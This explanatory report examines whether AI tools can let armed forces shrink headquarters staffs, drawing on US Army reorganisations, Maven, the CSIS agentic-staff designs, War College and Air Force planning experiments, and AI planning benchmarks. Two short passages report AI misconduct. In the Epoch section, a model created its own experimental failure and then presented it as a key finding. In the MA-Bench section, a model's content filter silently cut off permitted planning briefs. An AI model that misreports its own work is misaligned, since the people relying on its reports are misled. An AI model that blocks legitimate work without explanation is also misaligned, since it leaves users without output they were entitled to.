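The value of dispersal depends largely on whether the headquarters can carry on after losing one site. If all the logistics officers are at one site and all the intelligence officers at another, and the division cannot fight without both, dispersal could make matters worse. If each site had a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed, a division that needed all three of its sites would have a 66 per cent chance of losing at least one, compared with 30 per cent if everyone were together. Dividing each section between two sites would reduce its chance of being wiped out from 30 per cent to 9 per cent, but this requires at least two specialists in each field.

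A RUSI commentary on attacking Russian forces suggests judging a strike partly by how long the damaged system takes to work well enough again. By that measure, an enemy gains little from destroying a headquarters if another can quickly take over. Staff cuts make this harder because they remove the spare people who help another headquarters take over.

Cutting staff improves a command post's survival when it makes the site harder to detect or quicker to move. The benefit probably comes in steps, because many of the signs that reveal a command post come from its equipment. Removing three planners from a node of thirty leaves the same antenna transmitting and the same generator running, but removing fifteen might eliminate a generator and two vehicles, or let the whole node fit into one basement. Fewer people also means fewer phones, less foot traffic and fewer supply runs.

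Ukraine has significantly reduced the size of its command posts, according to *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, an Australian Army journal article that draws on three years of periodic visits to Ukrainian forces. The article also reports that an attack now depends on switching between drones, jamming, air defence and artillery at the right moments, which is difficult for a small headquarters to direct. A headquarters large enough to do so may not survive close to the front. The most successful Ukrainian method is to plan and rehearse the switches in advance, but units then have to delay when conditions change and cannot exploit a success beyond the planned objective.

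### When the sites are not independent

The 2.7 per cent figure holds only if the enemy has to find each node separately, but finding one may expose several. If every node uses the same antenna, an enemy who learns to recognise it can look for all of them. A prisoner or a captured map may give away the whole layout, and a drone can follow a vehicle from one node to the next.

The distance between parts of a command post also matters. According to Breaking Defense, Beagle and Slider proposed in 2023 splitting a division's main command post into half a dozen sub-nodes, joined by fibre-optic cables about 400 metres long. Every few hours, one sub-node would shut down and move a few hundred yards. The cables emit no radio signals, but their length keeps each sub-node within a very short drone flight of its neighbours.

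Even a small shared risk makes losing all three sites much more likely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy discovers something that exposes all three sites, and then destroys them together. Suppose also that each site's separate risk is lower than before, so that its total risk is still 30 per cent. The chance of losing all three is now about 11 per cent, four times the earlier figure.

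Using the same equipment everywhere also has the advantage of hiding headquarters among many less valuable targets. *Dynamic Support Relationships* explains that units of all kinds in Ukraine connect through satellite terminals placed away from their positions, so the enemy cannot tell from the traffic which terminal serves a headquarters. However, a single new detection method could threaten all of these headquarters.

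### Moving the staff to the rear

An army can also keep most of the staff away from the front and connect them by network. Wavell Room (2023), a British military website, reports that the British Army has been looking for ways to "strip" its forward headquarters by deploying only the people and equipment it needs there and leaving the rest in safe places. Lynch describes a version in which the commander and a handful of staff work from vehicles near the front and everyone else joins by video, perhaps from another country.

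Moving staff farther from the front keeps every specialist and puts fewer of them in danger, though how much safer they are depends on the distance. In Ukraine, *Dynamic Support Relationships* reports, observation is densest within 15 kilometres of the front and thins out to about 200. Brigades can strike up to 40 kilometres away, divisions up to 90 to 120, and higher echelons beyond 500. A staff that moved from 20 to 150 kilometres behind the front would escape most of the weapons that could have hit it, but not the longest-range ones. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance issued in October, warns that US territory "is no longer a sanctuary", so even bases at home may be at risk.

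Lynch objects that remote staffing still leaves a visible command element near the front. That is a serious problem for the commander and the few people in those vehicles, but it is not a reason to bring the rest of the staff forward. A more general weakness is that the remote staff cannot help the commander if the enemy cuts or jams the connection.

If the connection holds, the staff in the rear need not be small. The survival argument for replacing people with AI is therefore strongest for the forward element, where each extra person may need another seat in a vehicle that drones are trying to find and destroy. *How the Army Fights* calls for reducing "excess headquarters" for a different reason, to free resources for more useful capabilities.

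## What armed forces have cut, ordered and tried since 2025

Since 2025 the US military has cut headquarters posts and bought AI for its headquarters, often under the same orders. Showing that the software is replacing people requires evidence that an armed force actually cut the posts, that its staff had working AI systems, and that its leaders made the cut because of the AI. There are many examples of cuts and of new software, but leaders have seldom linked the two. The clearest case of such a link comes from Britain and concerns office administration.

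### The Army Transformation Initiative

On 30 April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US Army to merge or close headquarters he considered redundant. In the same memo he told it to have AI-driven command and control by 2027 in its division, corps and theatre headquarters, the last of which run the Army's forces across a whole region. The next day Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Randy George, the chief of staff, announced the Army Transformation Initiative to carry out these orders.

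Driscoll and George (2025), in *Letter to the Force*, treat AI and staff cuts separately. They mention AI under new equipment and promise that it will help command nodes make decisions faster. They put the removal of 1,000 posts from the Army's Pentagon headquarters under force structure and justify it by saying that soldiers should fill combat units. Collins (2025), in *Hegseth tasks Army to transform to leaner, more lethal force*, reports that Driscoll told Fox News the Army was "cutting some of the bloat". Driscoll did not suggest in either statement that AI would do the work of the people who left.

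The main cuts to headquarters are listed below. The figures for the two mergers are plans as of May 2025 and come from *Here Are All the Big Cuts and Changes Coming to the Army* (2025).

| Cut | Posts | Progress | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army's Pentagon headquarters | 1,000 | Army leaders reported it as done in May 2026 | Fill combat units, reduce "bloat" |
| Merger of Training and Doctrine Command with Futures Command | About 400 | Merged on 1 October 2025 | Put the design and training of the force under one headquarters |
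| Merger of Forces Command, Army North and Army South | 339 | Merged on 5 December 2025 | Focus on defending the US and working with nearby allies |
| Generals and admirals in all services | 20% of roughly 800 | Deadline of 1 January 2027 | Remove redundant posts, "accountability" |

The dates of the mergers come from the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026), last updated on 21 May 2026. It lists the cut of 1,000 Pentagon posts among the Army's intentions but not among the changes the Army has carried out. The evidence that the cut happened comes from the Army itself. In *On the Posture of the United States Army*, Driscoll and LaNeve (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May that the Army had reduced its headquarters by 1,000 personnel. They did not break the number down by rank or office, or say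 how many of the posts were already vacant, so it is impossible to tell whether the Army mainly removed people who write papers or people who review them.

The percentage cut also depends on what counts as the headquarters. It is 27 per cent of the 3,639 posts that GAO reported for the Army's secretariat and central staff in 2013, but closer to 7 per cent if the total includes the organisations that support the central staff. Both percentages are rough, because the size of the staff has probably changed since 2013.

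Most of the soldiers in these posts are staying in the Army. Officials said the mergers would shift soldiers to other posts without making the Army smaller, Newsday reported. Driscoll and LaNeve want to send majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels back to fighting formations. Division staffs need those ranks too, so a smaller Pentagon staff could leave some divisions with more staff officers. The Army's 2027 budget request would also add 18,300 soldiers.

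The merger of Training and Doctrine Command with Futures Command shows that downsizing and flattening are different. It replaced two four-star headquarters with one, which may need fewer people at the top. But the new command has three subordinate commands, each with a three-star headquarters, so an officer in one of them still has a three-star and a four-star headquarters between his desk and the Pentagon.

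Driscoll and LaNeve wrote that the mergers and cuts had improved decision-making, but gave no measurements. The Congressional Research Service warns that without agreed measures of success, Congress may not be able to tell whether the new organisation is better than the old one. Members of Congress had already complained about the lack of analysis behind the plan. In June 2025 Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said "we need to see your homework". Almost a year later Hegseth said he was taking another look at parts of the initiative, but he was answering a question about helicopters, so those parts may not include the staff cuts.

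Canter wrote in September 2026 that a typical action officer in the Pentagon does essentially the same work as one did in 1996 or even 1956. This is one officer's impression, but if AI had taken over the work of 1,000 people there, their former colleagues would probably have noticed. Many action officers presumably now use a language model to write their papers, but they still write them, and the papers still go round the same offices. Canter wants far more automation, although he fears that if only some teams automate, teams will work at speeds too different for them to coordinate.

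### Generals and civilians

Hegseth began cutting the number of generals and admirals in May 2025, saying this would remove "redundant force structure" (Copp, *Hegseth directs 20% cut to top military leadership positions*, 2025). In September 2026 he doubled one of the targets, from 10 to 20 per cent of roughly 800 posts, or about 160 people. He called this "accountability and long overdue", according to Associated Press' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026), while Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy pilot, accused him of purging a generation of leaders. Neither was talking about AI. Of all the cuts, this one looks most like the removal of senior layers that Jim Storr recommends. But it flattens a staff only if the general's reviewing role disappears too, and a colonel can easily take it over.

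Civilian jobs account for far more of the posts removed. The Pentagon eliminated roughly 78,000 in 2025, about a tenth of its civilian workforce, and a watchdog found that it had not assessed the impact (Noury, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, 2026). The Army's civilian workforce fell by 14 per cent, from 223,386 in June 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2025) to 191,675 in August 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), while the number of full-time soldiers rose by about 7,000.

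Most of these civilians were not headquarters staff, and the totals do not show how many worked for a commander. But when a civilian who kept a headquarters' accounts or databases leaves, an officer may have to do the job. The military staff would then be the same size but have less time for planning.

### New headquarters for drones

In the speech in which he doubled the cut to generals, Hegseth also announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters under a four-star officer that is to bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin work by 1 October. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but the officials in charge of the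 project wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if it does not.

A day after the speech, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to create its own command, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, under a three-star general. He also told the Army to set up a new office to buy autonomous systems (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). The Army had just cut its main buying offices from twelve to six, and the new office will be the seventh.

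An Army spokesman told Scanlon that details of the new command's structure would come later, so it isn't yet clear how many people it will need. It might take them from the Futures and Concepts Command, one of the three headquarters that came out of the 2025 merger, or need new posts. The two mergers together were supposed to save about 740 posts, and a pair of new commands could use up much of that saving. Drones are also a new function, which is something that has enlarged headquarters before.

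### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army is bringing AI into its field headquarters mainly through Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a programme to replace its older command systems. NGC2 has four layers. The transport layer carries data over satellite links and radios, the infrastructure layer provides the servers that process it, and the data layer lets different programs share it. The application layer is the software that staff use, including any AI tools.

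The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested the system in stages. Its September 2025 exercise, Ivy Sting 1, checked little more than whether data for artillery fire could pass over the new network, according to Breaking Defense (2025). By February 2026 the division could fire six networked artillery systems instead of one. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that it was also testing logistics software and ways to overcome jamming. Ellis, the division's commander, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that it had held five of these exercises in ten months, compared with one a year before. In May the division scattered its headquarters across the Colorado plain for an exercise called Ivy Mass.

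By then the 25th Infantry Division was testing NGC2 as well. In June the Army said it wanted to link two divisions through the system by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*). The defence company Anduril, which had run the prototype at the 4th Infantry Division, was to lead the work.

The biggest trial was Project Convergence Capstone 6, an exercise in the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The 4th Infantry Division was to fight with NGC2 instead of its older command systems. Senior officials called the exercise a success, although some of the hardware had trouble in the heat. In early August the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale (Terrill, 2026, *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*).

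In September, III Armored Corps in Texas became the first unit to replace its old network with NGC2 under the new plan. But Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, reports that it is getting only the transport and infrastructure layers for now. Its staff will have better satellite terminals and servers but will have to wait for the shared data and the applications. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, was to get all four layers, starting with software in October. Little more than three months before 2027, only two divisions had spent long with a prototype, and most of the headquarters in Hegseth's order were still waiting.

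The Army has published no comparison of the size of either division's staff before and after NGC2. Officials promote the system as a way to make decisions faster, not as a way to manage with fewer people. The only change to the 4th Infantry Division's staff that Breaking Defense describes is the addition of a "C2 Support Element" under the chief of staff, which brings in the new equipment and works with its suppliers. Some of that work should end once the system is established, but some may continue because a headquarters whose software changes every few weeks needs people to install it, test it and teach others to use it.

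A trial could fairly easily separate the effect of the software from the effect of a smaller staff. The same division could plan similar operations with its full staff on the old system, with its full staff on NGC2, and with a smaller staff on NGC2.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

People who argue that AI can shrink a staff often cite a figure from the XVIII Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Maven gives soldiers direct access to satellite images and other sensor data, and uses AI to highlight possible targets. It then passes each target from the analysts to the person who approves the strike, to the unit that fires, and back to analysts who assess the damage. Without Maven, staff do much of this work by hand.

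Probasco (2024) writes in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many people consider that cell the most efficient in US military history. It had more than 2,000 staff, she writes, while the corps had about 20, which is on its face a reduction of 99 per cent.

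The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because Probasco cites no document for it. Her study draws on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024 with members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors, and on one development exercise that her team watched. She does not attribute quotations to particular people. Many of her interviewees had built or used Maven and had good reason to be proud of it. She was also studying how the military managed to develop the software, not measuring how much it reduced the number of people needed.

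She does not define "performance" either. It could mean targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or the share of targets that were correct. An exercise can test the first two fairly well but is less useful for the third, because Scarlet Dragon begins with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. In Iraq, by contrast, the enemy was trying to hide and a mistake could kill civilians.

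The two totals may not cover the same jobs. More than 2,000 people is a lot for a single cell, and the 2003 figure may include people who gathered intelligence or supported the cell from elsewhere. The corps's 20-person cell also had outside help. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in developing Maven, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they went to the developers, who improved it. If the 2003 figure includes supporting staff, a fair comparison would include at least some of these developers.

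Even if the figure is right, AI explains only part of the difference. Maven also gave artillery staffs satellite data that had been hard to get, and it replaced manual requests and approvals with digital ones. An army could make both changes without AI. The comparison is also with a different organisation twenty years earlier, so it does not show that the corps cut anyone from its own staff.

Targeting suits automation because it involves many similar decisions, and a computer can compare images far faster than a person can. Other staff work is more varied. In the river crossing described earlier, Maven might find the enemy's guns on the far bank, but somebody would still have to work out whether the division had enough bridging equipment and could get its fuel across before a counterattack.

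Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to check a recommendation that looks routine, but rarely enough to investigate one that looks wrong.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military used Maven on a far larger scale in the war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November 2026, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. This is much better evidence than an exercise would be that armed forces can use such a system at scale, but it doesn't show that they used it well. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

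The number of strikes alone does not show how many people Maven can replace. That would also require a count of everyone who selected, checked and approved the targets, which the military has not released. The strikes may also have depended on earlier work. Staffs prepare target lists long before a war, so a force can hit many more targets in a day than its staff could find and check in a day.

### NATO, Ukraine and Britain

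NATO bought its own version of the Maven AI system in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. It wanted the system for intelligence, targeting and planning, and presented the purchase as a way to make decisions faster. It did not announce any staff cuts alongside the purchase.

Ukraine has changed its headquarters more than most countries, but mainly for reasons other than AI. Besides shrinking its command posts, in 2025 it began to replace temporary groupings, whose brigades came and went, with permanent corps that each command a stable set of brigades. The aim was for commanders to know their units and take responsibility for them. Delta, the Ukrainian forces' shared digital map and data system, works with AI software that recognises Russian vehicles in drone video. This probably helps small command posts to function, but Ukraine shrank them so that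 they would survive, not because software had replaced the staff.

Britain comes closest to giving AI and automation as a reason to move people out of staff jobs. The government published the *Strategic Defence Review* in June 2025 and accepted its recommendations. The review proposed automating 20 per cent of the Ministry of Defence's human resources, finance and commercial functions by July 2028. It also proposed moving military personnel from back-office jobs to the front line and cutting the cost of the civil service by at least 10 per cent by 2030. These are targets and do not show what automation has achieved.

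For combat, the review instead called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The British Army tried out an early version, Asgard, in Estonia in 2025, and promotes it as a way to find and strike targets faster. Like the Pentagon, Britain is adding headquarters as well as trimming them, and the review recommended a new command for cyber and electronic warfare. The jobs Britain has said it will automate are in personnel, finance and purchasing, not in a division's plans cell.

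## Designs for an AI-assisted staff and how they have been tested

Most of the headquarters described so far added AI without changing the staff's structure. In July 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, published *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, in which Jensen and Strohmeyer propose three designs for staffs organised around AI agents: the Networked, Relational and Adaptive staffs. They argue that the staff system armies inherited from Napoleon is too slow, and that a smaller staff with agents could plan in minutes instead of days. They give no headcounts, but the Networked Staff would have the most people and the Relational Staff the fewest.

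### One river crossing, three staffs

Jensen and Strohmeyer illustrate their designs with a force defending its ground. The river crossing described earlier is a harder case because it needs every staff section.

In the Networked Staff, the division keeps sections for intelligence, artillery, logistics and so on, but each shrinks to a small team with its own agent. The intelligence team and its agent work out where the enemy's guns probably are. These positions go straight to the artillery agent, which checks them against the ammunition in stock and drafts a list of targets to suppress before the first boats leave. The logistics agent calculates the fuel and bridging equipment needed. Officers in each section check their agent's conclusions before the commander sees them. Most of the people who now collect figures and draft documents would go, and Jensen and Strohmeyer expect fewer layers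 between the battlefield and the commander.

This design depends on the links between the agents. If jamming cuts off the intelligence agent, the artillery agent keeps working from outdated information about the enemy. The structure is also so flat that it may be unclear who settles a conflict, for instance when artillery ammunition and bridging equipment need the same road at the same hour. The officers who check the agents' work can also slow the process down.

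The Relational Staff turns the staff sections into AI agents. The agents form clusters, which Jensen and Strohmeyer call "netdoms", and each cluster runs the whole planning process in seconds. One cluster could plan a crossing at a single site while another planned for two sites and helicopters, and a third could look for weaknesses in both plans. The design keeps a person called a switcher, probably the commander, to compare the results and choose, but it removes nearly everyone else from the planning staff.

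The design's weak point is the commander. A commander without enough experience will not know what to ask the clusters or how to tell a good plan from a plausible one. There would be few trained switchers, and Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that China might try to kill, blackmail or deceive them. Adding more switchers reduces that danger, but they may then spend their time negotiating with one another.

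The Adaptive Staff cuts mainly specialists and organises the small group of people who remain by stage of work (planning, execution and assessment) instead of by field. The planners work with a planning agent that draws on doctrine and past river crossings. Operations agents then check its options against the division's fuel, equipment and estimates of the enemy, and send back corrections. If the division has equipment for only one bridge, a plan for two crossing sites goes back for revision before the commander sees it. If the river rises overnight, the agents revise the plan again.

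The weakness of this design is constant revision. Agents that wait for the latest data can hold up a decision, and an enemy who feeds them false data can keep the plan changing. Commanders may struggle to trace why it changed. A crossing also needs smoke, artillery, boats and bridges in a fixed sequence, which brigades cannot easily rehearse if the plan changes every few hours. Jensen and Strohmeyer therefore want explicit rules for when the information is good enough to act on.

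The three staffs would also cope differently with an error in their data. Suppose the supply database lists ten usable bridge sections, but four of them need repair. In the Networked Staff, an engineer checking the agent's estimate might know about the repairs. In the Relational Staff, every cluster uses the same database, so the commander gets several different plans that all rely on bridge sections the division can't use. Jensen and Strohmeyer suggest adjusting the clusters' settings to make their plans vary more, but that would not correct an error they all share. In the Adaptive Staff, the few remaining planners would catch the error only if one of them knew about bridging.

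Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge part of this problem. They cite the old saying that plans are worthless but planning is priceless, and accept that using AI agents could deprive an army of what its officers learn by planning.

### How CSIS scored the designs

The CSIS team collected more than 200 texts on sociology, the history of staffs, and American and Chinese military doctrine. It then gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and had them draw on these texts. The report does not name the versions used. The team asked each model to imagine a staff based on a particular sociologist's ideas, list its strengths and weaknesses, and assess how it would perform against three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a series of strikes on command centres and other valuable targets, and a landing. In the winter of 2024, officers who had served for more than ten years discussed the models' answers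 in three workshops of about ten officers each.

The three models also scored the designs, apparently out of five.

| Design | Blockade | Strikes | Landing | Overall average in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |

One of the Adaptive Staff's figures must be wrong, because its three campaign scores average 4.23, not 4.39. With an average of 4.23, the Adaptive Staff would still come first, but its lead over the Relational Staff would shrink from 0.49 to 0.33. One of Jensen and Strohmeyer's key findings is that the Adaptive Staff scored highest in every scenario, but their appendix puts the Relational Staff ahead in the landing. They think a landing may depend more on human coordination, which would presumably apply to a river crossing too. They add that the Relational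 Staff may be safer early in a blockade, when a person's restraint could stop an incident from turning into a war.

Three models gave each design a total of 90 scores. The differences between the designs are statistically significant, which means that the models rated the designs fairly consistently. Running the same models repeatedly measures their ratings more precisely but does not make the ratings more likely to be right. Agreement between the models adds little evidence that the ratings are right, because the models were trained on much of the same text. The models had also helped create the designs they scored.

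The models never scored today's staff, yet Jensen and Strohmeyer claim that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster than larger legacy organizations". Their appendix doesn't make that comparison, count options or measure time. No officers worked in any of the three staffs, and no opposing team attacked them.

At most, then, the scores are a reason to try one design before another. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative", and their main recommendation is a multiyear series of war games to test competing staff designs against the same threats. Including an ordinary division staff in those games would provide the missing comparison.

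The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI in the US military, paid for the CSIS report. Strohmeyer is director of agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, and the team assembled its texts on Donovan, a Scale AI product. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) makes a similar case, and two of its three writers, both Scale AI executives, acknowledge a commercial interest. An army should want somebody else to run the war games, although these interests don't make the designs bad.

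### "The machine said it was okay"

Officers have used Donovan in planning exercises at the US Army War College, with mixed results. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game on 18 July 2025 for students on a course for theatre army staff officers. One team had Donovan running GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier. Because of previous experiments, instructors had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the very start. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

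The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The team built on it, and about thirty minutes into the game the players realised it would not work. One of them still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the episode delayed the necessary changes and that the team nearly lost the game as a result.

Two biases affected the team. One was anchoring, in which the first answer people see influences all their later judgements. A team that starts from a finished plan tends to adjust it even when it should start again. This team anchored on the plan when it had no reason to doubt it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The member who defended the plan after evidence against it had emerged showed this second bias.

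An earlier exercise failed in a less obvious way. On 1 July 2025, a class of Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their proposal was much less aggressive than the one the AI, Donovan, first suggested, so they did not simply copy it. But they left out Taiwan, and Donovan did not mention it either. The instructor noticed the gap because he had seen other classes make the same omission since Taiwan faded from the news.

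Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and it is thin. They describe one team in one game and one class in one exercise, and they do not report how a similar team fared without the software. People also anchor on plans that other people write, so a forceful colonel who sketches a plan at the first meeting could have the same effect on a staff as Donovan did.

The Taiwan case is even weaker evidence against AI, since the students also missed Taiwan. It is more useful as evidence about staffs, because the person who caught the omission had not helped write the proposal and knew what earlier classes had produced.

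They advise planners to think about a problem before "running it by" the AI, and to stop using it whenever they lose track of the plan. They also want instructors to make models fail during officers' training, so that officers see what failure looks like.

### From StarCraft to the Air Force's experiments

Researchers have also compared AI plans directly with other plans. An early example is COA-GPT, the Army Research Laboratory's planning program, which its developers tested in 2024 in a military adaptation of the computer game StarCraft II. Using a version of GPT-4, it drafted courses of action in seconds and revised them when a person commented. But the developers compared it with programs that had learned the game by trial and error, not with officers.

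The US Air Force has since tested AI planning tools against people in its DASH experiments. In DASH-2, held in 2025, the tools produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked. Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, describes the software as about as accurate as the humans. It adds that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. A single flaw can therefore invalidate about a fifth of a tool's recommendations, though developers can evidently fix such flaws quickly.

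The results of DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, look much more impressive. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of those produced by the human planners, who came from the US, Canada and Britain.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants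 also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for their usual systems and data.

Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material. The humans forgot some of it under pressure, while the software always had all of it available. The company that made the best tool had also reworked every spreadsheet and text in the package so that its software could use them. In a war, somebody on the staff would have to do that preparation and repeat it whenever the data changed.

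The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure is for the human planners in general. A fairer comparison would match the best tool with the best human team, or a typical tool with a typical team. The Air Force did not name the companies, so readers cannot tell from the experiment which models did well.

Like these problems, a river crossing involves more fields than any one person knows. DASH-3 suggests that AI could help a small team most with the subjects its members know least. The team is also least able to spot a bad answer in those subjects. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, and said this increased her trust in the system. The War College team had used Donovan's plan as a starting point too.

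Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners on its own. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

### Current models on mission analysis

Governments keep most military planning software secret, which Park, Shim and Kim (2026) say makes it hard to judge how mature other countries' systems are. Their paper, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, proposes a South Korean system that would automate planning from mission analysis to the choice of a course of action, but does not test it.

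Scale AI has published a more informative test, with results unfavorable to the technology the company sells. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the step before a staff develops courses of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and running estimates. The documents include some unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. The models had to turn each set of documents into a brief of up to 3,000 words.

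The experts also wrote 1,257 requirements for a good brief, and GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, marked each one as met or not. A brief earns nine points for meeting a critical requirement, five for an important one and two for a minor one. It loses five or nine points for particular mistakes, such as treating a suspicion as a fact. The score is the total divided by the maximum, so a perfect brief gets 1.

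The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right and scored 0.57. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of the listed mistakes, but still averaged about three per brief, one or two of them critical. The main group of models did much better when more of the answer was already stated in the text they were given.

| What the item required | Share of items met |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
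| A conclusion that combines several facts | 49% |
| A judgement that appears in no document | 33% |

In one scenario, US forces have to protect Cuban civilians while planners also prepare for regime change in case they are ordered to carry it out. A good staff would recognize that it must keep the two missions separate, or the effort to protect civilians will look like the start of an invasion. In another item from the same crisis, the documents name seven partner governments, but the brief by Claude Opus 5 mentions only "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate but too vague for a logistics officer who needs to know which governments to ask for access to a port.

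Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues classify about 60 per cent of the missed items as omissions and fewer than 2 per cent as incorrect or unsupported statements. Models did best at restating constraints (72 per cent) and worst at working out what the commander would need to know before later decisions (31 per cent). On forces and resources, the subject that Donovan's plan neglected, they met 41 per cent of the requirements.

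These percentages do not show that the models are worse than a human staff, because nobody wrote human briefs for comparison. Each would take a planning team a week or more. A tired division staff that skips half the process might score below 62 per cent. The four experienced planners who graded some of the AI briefs also split two against two on 26 of the 190 verdicts they all gave. The results do show that an officer who receives such a brief has a lot to add, and must know the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

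A better-designed system might score higher. Each model answered a single prompt, without other agents to criticise its draft, so the test is little evidence of how well the CSIS designs would work. The word limit also lowered scores, and GPT-6 Astra's rose by 0.08 without it. Longer reasoning did not reliably raise scores.

Claude Fable 5.1 also had a content filter that cut off every brief in one crisis and four out of five in another, mid-sentence and without explanation. A military customer could presumably arrange for different filters, but an army that had already removed its planners would need to discover the problem before a war.

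A model that does well in a distant data centre may do much worse on a computer that fits in a command vehicle. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 tactical situations from wars since 1945 and found that field constraints severely weakened their decisions.

### Professional work outside the military

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tried to automate its own office work, which is more like the work of a Pentagon staff than like combat. It judged the AI output by the standards it applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. It had already removed basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at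 the first attempt.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An agent on a military staff could easily make the same kind of error, for example by losing contact with a supply depot and reporting that the depot was empty.

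Newer models have not yet met that standard either. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models did, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

Asking the same model to review the plan may not correct a staff's anchoring. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues note that earlier research found language models favouring their own output when they act as judges. They measured almost no such bias in their own test, but their judges marked briefs against a fixed list of requirements, which a staff reviewing a real plan would not have.

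### Which of the 2025 limits still hold

Wilcox and Metcalf base their case against AI staffs partly on the limitations of models in 2025. They cite an exercise with US Army North in which language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember anything beyond the text they could process at once.

The complaint about calculation is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics test and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. The evidence on geography is indirect. The DASH-3 tools planned routes, fuel and timing, but specialised software may have handled the routes. Memory is less of an obstacle than it used to be when the task is a single plan, since the longest set of documents in MA-Bench ran to 243,000 characters and still fitted into one prompt. A campaign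 produces far more text over several weeks, and none of these tests lasted that long.

Wilcox and Metcalf make a more ambitious claim. They argue that language models find patterns in past data and so are unable "by the nature of their very design" to reason about the unprecedented situations that war keeps producing. If this were true, improving the models would not remove the limitation.

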